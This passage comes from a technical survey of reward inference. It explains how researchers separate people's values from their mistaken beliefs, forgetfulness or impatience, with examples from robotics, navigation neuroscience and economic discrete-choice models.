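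The standard method assumes that the user knows what her buttons do, and it failed. If she wants to go east and wrongly thinks that Left takes her there, she ends up in the west, and the analyst concludes that she wanted something in the west. The same method recovered accurate rewards when it used the learned belief about the buttons instead.

### Learning rewards and dynamics together

Reddy and colleagues also tried learning the reward and the belief at the same time, using a method adapted from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016). This beat random behaviour but did much worse than learning the belief first.

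The original method had a different purpose. Herman and colleagues set out the problem with three unknowns: the agent's reward function, her beliefs about the dynamics, and the real dynamics. But in their experiments, they assumed that the agent knew the real dynamics and the analyst did not.

Herman and colleagues tested their method on a simulated agent crossing a landscape taken from a satellite photograph. The agent moves where it intends 80 per cent of the time on open ground, but only 30 per cent of the time in forest. The method had to learn two reward weights and 45 transition parameters, five for each of nine kinds of movement. The agent's choices are evidence about both the rewards and the transitions. A long detour around the forest, for example, suggests that forest is hard to cross, even if the agent has never been observed entering it. The method needed far fewer demonstrations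 than rivals that estimated the dynamics from observed movements alone, and its results carried over better to a second landscape.

The method combines evidence from the agent's observed movements and her choices, which works because her beliefs match reality. Once her beliefs can differ from reality, her movements are no longer evidence of what she expected, so both her expectations and her reward have to be inferred from her choices alone.

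The comparison in Reddy and colleagues' grid therefore partly reflects a difference in information, since their own method already had data from the user pursuing known goals. They connect the poor result of learning rewards and beliefs simultaneously to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. A more direct explanation is that one task's 147 numbers cannot determine both 49 unknown rewards and a nearly unrestricted belief.

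### Twelve people land a spacecraft

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on real people using Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a small craft between two flags. The flags can stand in nine places, each a separate task. The assumed reward function gives a large bonus for landing between the flags and a large penalty for crashing or flying out of bounds. It also discourages speed, tilt and moving away from the landing site. Twelve people took part. After 9 to 18 practice games, each played 45 games with assistance and 45 without, and the researchers varied which came first.

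The researchers built the belief family from the game's seven physics settings, which include engine power and game speed. They could run the game with any settings but had no convenient formula for the results, so they drew 100 random combinations and fitted a probability to each. Game speed mattered far more than the other six settings, so they also searched over it alone, leaving the rest at their real values.

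The inferred game speed was lower than the real one. In a slower game, the forces are weaker and the craft falls more gently. This fits Reddy and colleagues' impression that people played as though they underestimated gravity, and therefore often hit the ground.

The assistance program can use this belief without any information about where the player wants to land. Each time she presses a key, it calculates where the craft would have gone next in the slower game, then carries out the action that has the most similar result in the real game.

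Players succeeded significantly more often with assistance and crashed significantly less often. The appendix plots the rates and gives the test statistics for the differences, which are $F(1,11) = 109.58$ for successes and $F(1,11) = 126.33$ for crashes, both with $p < 0.0001$. Players also rated their experience from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Without assistance | With assistance |
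|---|---|---|
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |

This is good evidence that the assistance works, but weaker evidence that players had the inferred belief. A player who knows exactly how fast the craft falls but takes half a second to react would also crash a lot, and her key presses would also look better suited to a slower game. Assistance would help her too, because it reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent. Players made 18 actions a minute without assistance and 84 with it, so the pace of the game may well have been part of their difficulty. Reddy and colleagues' model does not include reaction time, whereas some models of steering include a delay in what the person perceives.

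They acknowledge that they could not check the inferred model directly, because nobody knows a human player's true internal model. They also suggest that people might understand the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. This distinction may not matter for assistance, but it would matter to a teacher, since explaining gravity would not help a player who already understands it.

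Reddy and colleagues assisted each player using a belief inferred from the pooled games of earlier players, and they checked that the player's own games led to the same belief. This agreement suggests that players share a mistake, but a shared limitation, such as human reaction time, would also produce it.

The study did not infer anyone's values. The researchers assumed that every player wanted what the reward function describes, and inferred beliefs on that basis. If a player simply enjoyed flying fast, the method would treat her taste as an error about physics. This reverses the mistake in the commuter example, where the analyst took a false belief about traffic for a love of the sea. (Other researchers later used the same game to test how far a wrong model of the player distorts inferred rewards.)

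The small belief family therefore made it possible to learn a belief from 45 games per player, but the rewards still had to be known. Reddy and colleagues say their algorithm can in principle work without known rewards, but that in practice this usually made the correct dynamics too difficult to learn. They add that a family with more parameters would need a better way to rule out false solutions than their two remedies.

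### A preference for accurate beliefs

Instead of excluding beliefs, an analyst can treat them as less probable the further they are from reality. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this by choosing the reward function and belief that together maximise

$$\sum_{t}\Big[\log \pi(a_t|s_t) + \lambda \log \hat p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

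The first term is high when the reward and the belief explain the demonstrator's choices, and the second is high when her supposed belief predicts what actually happened next. The analyst sets $\lambda$ according to how accurate they expect her beliefs to be.

The cautious walker at the lake values the far side at 2. Where the ice holds nine times in ten, her choices show only that $qr = 1.4$, so the second term alone decides between the possible pairs of $q$ and $r$. It is highest when $q$ equals the recorded frequency of 0.9, which makes $r$ about 1.56 instead of 2. This holds for any $\lambda$ above zero, so even a weak preference for accuracy gives the same result as assuming that she makes no mistakes when her choices cannot distinguish her beliefs from her values. If her choices do carry some evidence about her beliefs, $\lambda$ sets how much of it the analyst needs before concluding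 that she is wrong.

Wei and colleagues liken their weakest prior to Herman and colleagues' method. But the version Herman and colleagues tested, in which belief and reality are equal, maximises this same sum with $\lambda = 1$.

Wei and colleagues were mainly interested in building machines that perform well after learning from a fixed set of records, without further practice. They show that a large $\lambda$ helps with this, for a reason that comes from the softmax formula, $\log \pi(a|s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. When the analyst adds these terms along a recorded path, with discounting, each later state's value appears once inside $Q$, as an expectation, and once with a minus sign on arrival. If her beliefs about the recorded moves are accurate, the two cancel on average. This leaves

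$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big].$$

Maximising this expression raises the rewards along the demonstrated path and lowers $V(s_0)$, the best policy's expected reward from the starting point in the believed world. A large $\lambda$ prevents the belief from changing much where there are records, so the maximisation can lower $V(s_0)$ only by making unrecorded moves turn out badly. A machine that plans in this pessimistic world avoids situations its records do not cover, where its model is most likely to be wrong.

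This pessimism is useful for a robot, but it is a doubtful description of what a person believes. The method may infer that she expected bad outcomes from routes she never considered.

With a very small $\lambda$, the method instead infers beliefs that are too optimistic about the moves she did make. Wei and colleagues show this on a grid of 25 squares, where a demonstrator with correct beliefs walks from one corner to the opposite one. They describe rewards as a distribution over possible target squares, so the correct answer puts a weight of 1 on the far corner. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the method gave that corner a weight of 0.21 and put much of the rest on squares well away from it. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the corner received 0.43, and most of the remaining weight was on squares next to it. Raising $\lambda$ to 10 changed the inferred rewards little further. At the lowest setting, the inferred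 belief also included many impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal. These resemble the degenerate solution that Reddy and colleagues describe for a single task.

Their larger tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator, to model a half-cheetah, a hopper and a two-legged walker. The program had ten demonstrations by a skilled controller and a larger set of recorded movements at one of three quality levels. Across the nine combinations of body and records, Wei and colleagues' two algorithms outperformed the others in six, nearly matched the best in two and did clearly worse in one. In that case, the records probably covered too little of the skilled behaviour, which made the algorithms too cautious.

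These scores measure how well the resulting controller moves, not whether the inferred rewards or beliefs are correct. The demonstrators were also skilled controllers, so a prior that favours accurate beliefs suited them. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of a prior for biased human demonstrators to future work.

### Rating a robot one misunderstands

People can also be wrong about what a machine is able to do. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, describe a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood floors, so it avoids the living room. An owner who doesn't know about the problem gives it a low rating for leaving that room dirty. A program that assumes she knows about the problem may conclude that she dislikes the way the robot cleaned the other rooms.

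Gong and Zhang infer rewards and beliefs together from such ratings. They assume that the person works out how the robot ought to act, given her own goals and beliefs, and rates it by how well it conforms. If $\pi$ is the policy she expects and the robot takes $n$ actions, her average rating is

$$\text{highest rating} \times \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(a_t|s_t)\Big)^{1/n}.$$

They tested this on a grid of 49 squares with one desirable and one undesirable corner. In one version, the simulated person thinks the robot's Up and Down commands are reversed, and in the other she is wrong about all four commands. The table gives the distance between the inferred and true values, so lower numbers are better.

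| Method | Rewards, two commands reversed | Beliefs, two commands reversed | Rewards, all four wrong | Beliefs, all four wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and Zhang | 12.17 | 0.06 | 12.61 | 0.08 |
| Variant of Herman and colleagues' method | 16.43 | 0.38 | 17.62 | 0.57 |
| Gong and Zhang, assuming correct beliefs | 26.72 | 0.56 | 23.96 | 0.91 |
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning, assuming correct beliefs | 23.32 | 0.56 | 28.02 | 0.91 |

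When the person's beliefs about Up and Down were reversed, the two methods that assumed correct beliefs inferred roughly the opposite of the true rewards. If the person wants the robot at the top but thinks that Up sends it down, she approves of Down. A program that assumes she understands the commands then infers that she wants the robot at the bottom. This only happens if she keeps believing that Up sends the robot down while watching it go up, which real people might not do for long.

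The belief family here is hardly restricted, since every pair of state and action has its own unknown distribution. Gong and Zhang admit that the solution is not unique and that also learning the dynamics makes this problem worse. Their good results are probably due in part to their priors and to a reward function that depends only on the robot's distance from the two corners.

Gong and Zhang also ran a small study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks. In the study, a robot fetches coffee, sometimes in the rain, and may spill the coffee if it also holds an umbrella. Twelve valid participants saw a wheeled robot and another 12 saw a humanoid. Each group saw only seven demonstrations, to limit how much people could learn by watching. Gong and Zhang had set up the humanoid to spill less, but people expected it to spill more (an average answer of 3.58 out of 5, against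 2.92 for the wheeled robot). People also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83).

From the ratings, Gong and Zhang's method reproduced both differences. The version that assumed correct beliefs got the second backwards, inferring that people cared more about the wheeled robot getting wet. This result is encouraging but limited, because it only tests whether the method puts two group averages in the right order. The robot's appearance also changed what people believed and what they wanted. If it had changed only their beliefs, the difference between the groups would have been separating data.

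### Changing beliefs while the goal stays the same

A later experiment from the same research group did change only beliefs, as far as instructions can. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, asked 211 people to help plan routes for a cartoon elf who wants a cookie and must not fall into holes. Participants were randomly assigned to read either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery near the edges. They then gave three kinds of feedback: choosing between two routes, correcting a route, and blocking a route so that the elf had to replan. They never saw the elf move, so they could not learn from the results.

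People who had read the warning favoured routes further from the edges in all three kinds of feedback. The groups differed by about one standard deviation. An analyst who assumed that people's beliefs were correct would have to attribute this difference to their values, although everyone had the same goal.

Participants also rated how likely the elf was to slip. In a statistical analysis, this belief accounted for slightly over half of the difference when the pictures showed grass and about a third when they showed ice. The rest of the difference may have arisen because one question about slipping measured the belief imperfectly, or because the instructions also influenced people in some other way. Shaheen and colleagues do not infer rewards or propose a remedy. They say the closest study to theirs is a 2025 one by Dandekar and colleagues, which found that people's preferences between an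 AI agent's behaviours depend on what they think the agent can do.

In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026), an operator and a robot steer a system together, and the operator may be wrong about how the robot will act. The controller updates its description of the operator as they work, but the designers fix the goal in advance. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) does not model beliefs at all. It trains a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of flawed behaviour paired with the rewards behind it. The model came close to the best possible score on an earlier benchmark of suboptimal behaviour. This approach needs known rewards for all its training examples, and it relies on new demonstrators making the same kinds of mistakes as the people in those examples.

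## Steering to an unseen target: estimating costs, assumed dynamics and memory

The Lunar Lander study could infer beliefs about physics only because the researchers took the players' goal as known. Neuroscientists who study navigation would like to estimate both how an animal thinks its movements work and, at the same time, how much it minds the effort of making them. In one of their experiments, the firefly task, a person or monkey uses a joystick to steer across a virtual plain. A target, the "firefly", flashes on the ground and vanishes. The subject steers to where she remembers it and stops, and earns a reward if she is close enough. The specks that make up the ground keep disappearing, so there are no landmarks. But their movement past her, called optic flow, shows roughly how fast she is going, and she has to add up these speeds to keep track of where she is.

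In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) analyse this task with inverse rational control. They assume that the subject does whatever is best in the world she believes she is in. Parameters $\phi$ describe the real task, which the experimenter knows, and parameters $\theta$ describe the task as the subject understands and values it. They aim to infer $\theta$ from her steering.

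### Ten numbers for one navigator

Suppose the subject is moving in a straight line. She pushes the joystick by $u_t$ and thinks that each unit of push moves her $\hat g$ metres, while optic flow suggests that she moved $y_t$ metres. In simplified form, her estimate of how far she has travelled becomes

$$\hat x_{t+1} = \hat x_t + (1-K)\,\hat g\,u_t + K\,y_t,$$

where $K$, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to optic flow. Kwon and colleagues use a fuller version called an extended Kalman filter. It sets the weight according to how noisy the subject takes each source to be, and it also tracks how uncertain she is.

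Chen, Noel and colleagues (2024), in *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation*, later applied the method to people. Their model has five kinds of parameter, each with one version for moving forward and one for turning, which makes ten numbers per person:

| Parameter | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Control gain | How far she thinks a push of the joystick moves or turns her |
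| Process noise | How unreliable she thinks the joystick is |
| Observation noise | How noisy her sense of her own motion is |
| Initial uncertainty | How unsure she is at the start |
| Action cost | How much she minds moving the joystick |

Only the action cost describes what she values. The analyst assumes that she wants to reach the target and measures the cost relative to this known reward. A larger family could also include how close to the target she thinks she has to stop.

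### One controller for the whole family

To judge a candidate $\theta$, the analyst needs to know how someone with those assumptions and costs would steer. Solving that planning problem separately for every candidate would be very slow, so Kwon and colleagues train a single neural-network controller for the whole family. Each practice run uses a new, randomly drawn $\theta$, which the controller receives as an input along with the current belief. After enough practice, the controller can produce roughly the best joystick movement for any belief and any $\theta$ in the range.

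The program then searches for the $\theta$ that best explains a real subject. The experimenter has a record of her positions $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, but not of what she perceived. The program therefore draws 50 possible sequences of perceptions $o_t$, works out the beliefs $b_t$ that each would have produced, and adjusts $\theta$ to increase

$$\sum_{l=1}^{50}\sum_t \Big[\log O\big(o_t^{(l)}\,|\,s_t;\theta\big) + \log \pi\big(a_t\,|\,b_t^{(l)};\theta\big)\Big].$$

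The first term is high when the imagined perceptions are plausible given where she really was. The second is high when someone with the resulting beliefs would have acted as she did. The term for how the joystick really moved her depends only on $\phi$, so it drops out. The program then draws new perceptions using the improved $\theta$ and repeats until the estimate settles.

Kwon and colleagues tested the method on simulated subjects with known parameters. They used 500 trajectories of about 5 to 15 time points each, a realistic number because laboratory subjects repeat the task hundreds of times. The estimates were close to the true values. The errors in the two control gains shrank roughly with the square root of the number of trajectories, so halving the errors took about four times as much data.

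Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) published an earlier version under the same title, with tests on a smaller family. In one dimension they recovered a control gain and a noise level, and nearly all the true values fell inside the 95 per cent confidence intervals. In two dimensions they recovered two gains and a noise level. These parameters all describe how the subject thinks she moves, so the tests did not show that the method can separate beliefs from values. By contrast, *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) included subjective costs among the unknowns. Its simulated agent foraged for food in two boxes, and 5,000 time points were enough to estimate its parameters with only slight errors.

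### Why a subject might stop short

Suppose a subject always stops before she reaches the target. She may find steering tiring, or she may think she is moving faster than she is. To see when her behaviour can distinguish the two, ignore noise and optic flow for a moment, and let each unit of push really move her one metre. The target is $D$ metres away, and she chooses her total push $a$ to minimise

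$$(D - \hat g a)^2 + c\,a^2,$$

where $c$ is her effort cost. The best choice is $a = \hat g D/(\hat g^2 + c)$, which is also the distance she really travels. If she overestimates her speed by a quarter and doesn't mind effort ($\hat g = 1.25$, $c = 0$), she stops 80 per cent of the way to the target. If she judges her speed correctly but dislikes effort ($\hat g = 1$, $c = 0.25$), she also stops at 80 per cent. This holds at every distance, so her stopping points cannot separate the two explanations, however many targets the analyst uses.

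The result depends on the squared penalty for missing. In the real task, a subject succeeds if she stops anywhere within a certain distance of the target. Suppose that distance is 0.6 metres, success is worth 1, and effort costs 0.2 per metre. A subject who minds effort then stops as soon as she is close enough, or does not set out at all if the journey would cost more than 1. One who overestimates her speed still aims for the target itself:

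| Distance to target | Overestimates speed by a quarter | Minds effort, squared penalty | Minds effort, fixed reward zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.6 m | 1.6 m | 1.4 m |
| 3 m | 2.4 m | 2.4 m | 2.4 m |
| 4 m | 3.2 m | 3.2 m | 3.4 m |
| 6 m | 4.8 m | 4.8 m | Does not set out |

Daptardar and colleagues found the same kind of threshold in their one-dimensional task, where it was best to head for the target unless it was too far away to justify the effort. So with a fixed reward zone, using a range of distances can distinguish a false belief about speed from a dislike of effort. But this works only if the analyst knows how the subject's reward depends on where she stops, so it is again identification by functional form.

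A test that changes the optic flow depends less on the shape of the reward. If the subject who overestimates her speed gives flow half the weight ($K = 0.5$), she thinks she has moved 1.125 metres for every real metre, and stops at 89 per cent of the distance. Without flow, she stops at 80 per cent. The subject who dislikes effort stops at 80 per cent in both conditions, at least under the squared penalty. *Context-invariant beliefs are supported by dynamic reconfiguration of single unit functional connectivity* describes a version of the task with a fiftyfold reduction in flow, in which monkeys have to rely heavily on what they have learned about the joystick. It also cites evidence that people in sparse flow rely on an expectation that they are moving slowly, which would make them overshoot. Reducing the flow also makes the subject less certain of her position, which may change how she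 plans, so it is not a perfect exclusion restriction.

Another option is to change how fast the joystick really moves her. For such an experiment, *Sensory Evidence Accumulation Using Optic Flow in a Naturalistic Navigation Task* models travel time $T$ in terms of target distance $r$ and average speed $v$:

$$\log T = w_r \log r + w_v \log v.$$

A subject who keeps track of distance takes half as long when she moves twice as fast, so $w_r = 1$ and $w_v = -1$, whereas $w_v = 0$ for a subject who just holds the joystick for a practised length of time. The researchers concluded that both monkeys and people rely on optic flow. This makes $\hat g$ hard to estimate, because the more weight a subject gives to flow, the less her assumed gain affects what she does. At $K = 1$, the assumed gain has no effect on her estimate of distance.

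### Monkeys and people

In *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, Chen (2022) reports that a fitted model captured a monkey's behaviour well. According to the model, the monkey changed how much weight it gave to its senses when the controls behaved unexpectedly, and it valued targets straight ahead more than targets to the side. This preference may reflect value, but targets to the side would also look less attractive if turning is tiring or makes the monkey less sure where it is. A good fit doesn't show which explanation is right.

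Chen and colleagues (2024) compared 14 autistic people with 25 non-autistic people. The autistic participants followed more sharply curved paths and accelerated faster at the start of each trial. In the fitted models, these differences came mainly from a lower estimate of how fast the joystick turned them, along with lower action costs. This division between belief and value is plausible, because someone who underestimates how much she is turning will turn too far, and someone who minds moving the joystick less will push it harder.

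However, the evidence for these differences is limited. For each parameter, the difference between the groups was small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. Chen and colleagues separated the groups better by using a weighted combination of the parameters, chosen to tell the groups apart. But with 39 people and at least eight parameters, such a combination would separate any two groups to some extent by chance, and they report no test on new participants. The only check on the parameter estimates was that the fitted models reproduced the participants' behaviour.

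Some of the same researchers reached a different conclusion using a different family. In *Increased variability but intact integration during visual navigation in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Noel, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues fitted the reliability of people's senses and the strength of their prior expectations. They found that autistic participants differed in variability, but that their expectations and their ability to add up speeds into a position were intact. Both accounts may be partly right, but each study could only find differences that its own parameters describe.

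### Poor eyesight or a liking for light

People also go out of their way to get a better view, and an observer can mistake this for a preference. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, study this with a simulated agent that has to reach a target in a room with a light on one side. The agent's sense of its own position has an error with standard deviation $\sigma|x-5|$, where $x$ is its horizontal position. It therefore sees perfectly at the light, where $x = 5$, and worse further away. Its total cost is

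$$(\mathbf{x}_T - \mathbf{p})^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Big[\tfrac12 \mathbf{u}_t^2 + c\,(x_t - 5)^2\Big].$$

The terms penalise missing the target $\mathbf p$, using effort and being far from the light. An agent with $c = 0$ doesn't value being near the light, but if its eyesight is poor (a large $\sigma$) it will still go there first to find out its own position.

Straub and colleagues do not assume, as Kwon and colleagues do, that the observer can see the agent's control signals, which in a person would be muscle commands or nerve activity. Their method tracks a probability distribution over the agent's current beliefs. At each step, it uses this distribution to predict where the agent will go, then updates the distribution based on where the agent went. Multiplying the predicted probabilities of the observed moves gives the likelihood of a set of parameters. The calculation treats movements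 and beliefs as approximately linear and Gaussian, so Straub and colleagues expect it to be inaccurate if, for example, the agent thinks it could be in either of two separate places.

In their main demonstration, they simulated 100 trajectories of an agent with $c = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.2$. Their method recovered values close to both. They compared it with a baseline that allows for noise in the agent's actions but doesn't model its limited eyesight. The baseline found the target but attributed the detour to a desire to be on that side of the room.

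They also ran tests on four other tasks, each with 100 sets of parameters and 50 trajectories per set. The unknowns were the cost of effort, the cost of still moving at the end, the motor noise and the observation noise. The table gives the median error as a fraction of the true value:

| Task | Straub and colleagues' method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-jointed arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
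| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Swinging a pendulum upright | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Moving a cart with a pole balanced on it | 0.41 | 3.82 |

These figures combine costs with noise levels, and in the reaching task the baseline did especially badly on noise. They therefore don't show how much better the method is at inferring what an agent wants. An appendix reports a larger, more informative test with the light. Across 100 sets of parameters, the two methods estimated $c$ about equally well, and the baseline was better at locating the target but failed completely at estimating $\sigma$. All the agents in this test had a $c$ of at least 0.01, so none was indifferent to the light, as the agent in the demonstration was. The demonstration therefore shows that ignoring poor eyesight can create a false preference, but not that it usually does.

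Straub and colleagues' agents also plan with a correct model of their own noise. They are often uncertain, but unlike a subject who misjudges her joystick, they are not systematically wrong about how the world works.

### A memory that fades

In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) consider an agent that understands the world correctly but forgets what it has seen. The agent moves through a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a left and a right arm. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and the agent must go to the arm with the same object. If it does, it earns 1 minus a penalty of up to 0.9 for the time taken. Otherwise it earns nothing.

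One parameter, $\theta$, controls forgetting. At every step, each sighting of the object in the agent's memory disappears with probability $\theta$, and the agent forms its beliefs from those that remain. A sighting survives $n$ rounds of forgetting with probability $(1-\theta)^n$, which is 22 per cent for $\theta = 0.4$ and three rounds. If the agent saw the object on three successive steps, and those sightings have now been through three, four and five rounds, the chance that at least one survives is 37 per cent.

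In simulation, an agent with perfect memory glances at the object and goes straight to the correct arm. At $\theta = 0.4$ it looks several times before leaving, and at $\theta = 0.7$ it sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check. At $\theta = 1$ it skips the room and guesses. These results also assume that each agent plans as well as possible for its own level of forgetfulness, as the sophisticated diner plans for temptation. The family doesn't include agents that don't realise how forgetful they are, which might leave after one glance.

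An observer who sees what happens in the maze, but not the agent's memory, would have to consider every way that memory could have decayed, and the number of possibilities grows very quickly. Zhu and colleagues approximate the calculation with a nested particle filter. The outer level is a set of candidate values of $\theta$. For each candidate, the inner level is a collection of possible memories, called particles. When the agent acts, the filter adds the latest observation to each memory, applies forgetting at the candidate rate and computes what the agent would then believe. It gives more weight to memories whose resulting beliefs make the observed action likely. A candidate $\theta$ gains weight if its memories make the action likely on average.

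To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the agent turns back towards the room three rounds after a single sighting. An agent that still remembers the object would do this 2 per cent of the time, and one that has forgotten it, 70 per cent. The probability of turning back is then 0.02 if $\theta = 0$, 0.55 if $\theta = 0.4$ and 0.66 if $\theta = 0.6$. Observing this action almost rules out perfect memory, but it is only 1.2 times as probable under 0.6 as under 0.4. Zhu and colleagues' filter also had difficulty distinguishing these two values. For an agent whose true value was 0.4, the filter's estimate wavered between 0.4 and 0.6 before settling on 0.4.

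The researchers tested the filter on agents with $\theta$ from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.1. After 100 steps, the average error was 0.0087, with a standard error of 0.0035. The error had fallen by 90 per cent after 45 steps and by 95 per cent after 78, and most of the improvement came in the first two or three trips through the maze. When agents acted very randomly, the filter took longer and ended with a larger error. But the filter only had to choose among the same 11 values that the agents could have, so the small average error means that it nearly always chose the right one. A real person's rate of forgetting could fall between those values.

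The filter also had the rules of the maze, the form of the forgetting and the best policy for each $\theta$, and the reward was fixed. The experiment therefore shows that the filter can recover a belief parameter, but not that it can recover values. If an agent went back to the room because it liked looking at the ball, the filter would estimate that it had a bad memory. Zhu and colleagues say that their model of forgetting is probably too simple for realistic agents.

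They also simulated an assistant that could stay silent, remind the agent of what it had seen or, at a higher cost, tell it where to go. The assistant learned to leave agents with good memories mostly alone. It gave reminders to moderately forgetful agents and more direct instructions to those with $\theta$ of 0.9 or above, who would probably forget a reminder immediately. If an agent remembered well but liked the ball, an assistant that mistook this liking for forgetfulness would waste reminders on it.

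### Agents drawn from the assumed family

Kwon, Straub, Zhu and their colleagues all test recovery the same way. They choose parameters from a family, simulate an agent with them, fit the same family to the agent's behaviour and compare the estimates with the true values. Success shows that the program works and that the data are sufficient to distinguish members of the family. It can't show that real people belong to the family, because the tests use only agents simulated from it.

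The subject who stops short shows that a successful test can mislead. Suppose an analyst's family includes effort costs but assumes that everyone judges her own speed correctly. Using the squared penalty, the analyst simulates an agent with $c = 0.25$, which stops at 80 per cent of the distance. The analyst correctly infers that $c = 0.25$, and the test would succeed for any other cost too. Then the analyst tests a real person who does not mind effort but overestimates her speed by a quarter. She also stops at 80 per cent, so the analyst again infers that $c = 0.25$ and wrongly concludes that she finds steering tiring.

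Checking that the fitted model reproduces her behaviour, as both studies by Chen did, would not reveal the mistake, because the model predicts her stopping points exactly. Daptardar and colleagues acknowledge that a fit to real data does not imply that the animal's policy falls within their model class. The assumed form of the costs can also be wrong. *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs* points out that models of perception and action very often use quadratic costs, although several earlier studies suggest other shapes.

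Predicting behaviour in new conditions is a stronger test. If the experimenter made accuracy four times as important, the analyst's model would predict that the person stops at 94 per cent of the distance, but she would still stop at 80 per cent.

Researchers can also test a method on real people whose goals they have set. In *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys*, the researchers used simulations to find features of behaviour that distinguish two control objectives. They then instructed people to pursue one objective or the other, and used those features to infer which one each person was following. They applied the method to monkeys, which they could not instruct, only after this validation. Because the movements came from people rather than from the researchers' model, the test could have failed if the model had been badly wrong. Experimenters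 could similarly test inferences about beliefs by training people on a joystick with one gain and then changing it without warning, although people would hold the false belief only until they noticed the change.

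## Present bias and mistaken expectations in economic field data

Economists who study why people skip medical tests or stop working can seldom train their subjects and then change the controls, as an experimenter can with a joystick. They mostly have records of what people did in the circumstances they faced. Their counterpart of inverse reinforcement learning is dynamic discrete choice, in which the analyst observes many people choosing repeatedly among a few options and infers the rewards behind those choices. The model is the same soft Bellman equation with softmax choice, but economists usually want the rewards to predict the effect of an untried policy. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, which had varied too little for economists to predict the effect of a cut from past sales alone. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore inferred what car owners wanted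 and simulated other tax rates. Such a forecast can go wrong if the analyst treats short-sighted or misinformed people as patient and well informed.

### Impatience looks like indifference

A woman can have a medical check-up this year. It costs her 1 unit of reward in time and discomfort, and it brings a benefit worth $b$ a year later. If $\gamma$ is her discount factor, her log-odds of going are $\gamma b - 1$. She goes half the time, so $\gamma b = 1$. This is the lake equation again, with the discount factor in place of the believed chance that the ice will hold. She may be patient and care little about the benefit, or impatient and care about it a great deal:

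| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Value of the benefit $b$ | How often she would go if the benefit came at once | How often she would go if paid 0.5 on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 51% | 62% |
| 0.80 | 1.25 | 56% | 62% |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 73% | 62% |
| 0.25 | 4.00 | 95% | 62% |

Magnac and Thesmar (2002) proved a general version of this, which Abbring and Daljord (2019) restate and build on in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. For any discount factor from 0 up to, but not including, 1, some set of rewards reproduces the observed choices exactly, and that set is unique once the analyst fixes the reward of a reference option. No record of choices and states can therefore be evidence against any discount factor. The formula of Cao and colleagues implies the same, since it produces a reward function for any $\gamma$ the analyst chooses. Many researchers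 respond by assuming a plausible value, such as 0.95.

The ambiguity does not affect some predictions. In every row of the table's last column, a payment on the day raises attendance to 62 per cent, because it adds the same amount to her log-odds. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026), who show more generally that data can determine some predictions even when they leave the rewards undetermined. But bringing the benefit forward has a very different effect in each row, and working out how much she values her health requires knowing which row is right.

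### A change that affects only the future

Researchers can learn the discount factor from a variable that changes people's prospects without changing what they get today. The assumption that a variable does this is an exclusion restriction, like the one about the condition of the ice at the lake.

Suppose women in two towns decide this year whether to register with a clinic. Only those who register decide next year whether to have a scan. In the first town, the clinic has announced that it will open a nearby branch next year. Registering today is worth $r$ in both towns, while not registering and declining the scan are each worth 0.

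The analyst can work out how attractive next year is from what women do when it arrives. Under softmax choice, the value of having the option of a scan is minus the logarithm of the probability of declining it. If 20 per cent of registered women decline in the first town and 50 per cent in the second, the option is worth 1.61 and 0.69, a difference of 0.92. This year, 57 per cent of women register in the first town and 39 per cent in the second, so their log-odds of registering differ by 0.73. The discount factor is the ratio of the two differences:

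$$\gamma = \frac{0.73}{0.92} \approx 0.8.$$

Substituting this back gives $r = -1$, so registering is a nuisance that women put up with for the sake of the scan.

Applied researchers often use this kind of reasoning informally. Abbring and Daljord mention a study of demand for game consoles, in which expectations about future games affect the value of owning a console later but not now. They also mention a study of textbooks, in which the expected resale price likewise affects later value but not current value. A study of mobile phone plans starts from customers' last decision, when they have no future to consider, then uses the decision before it to find the discount factor, much as in the clinic example.

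The calculation is sensitive to small failures of the restriction. If women in the first town also found registering 0.1 units less of a nuisance, the same method would give a discount factor of 0.91. A difference of 0.2 would give 1.02, which the model does not allow.

The method also needs the prospects to differ enough. If the new branch did not change how many women had the scan, both differences would be zero, and the analyst could learn nothing about patience from the comparison even if the restriction were true. Magnac and Thesmar state this requirement as a rank condition. The analyst can check that condition in the data, but usually has to justify the restriction itself with an argument from outside the data.

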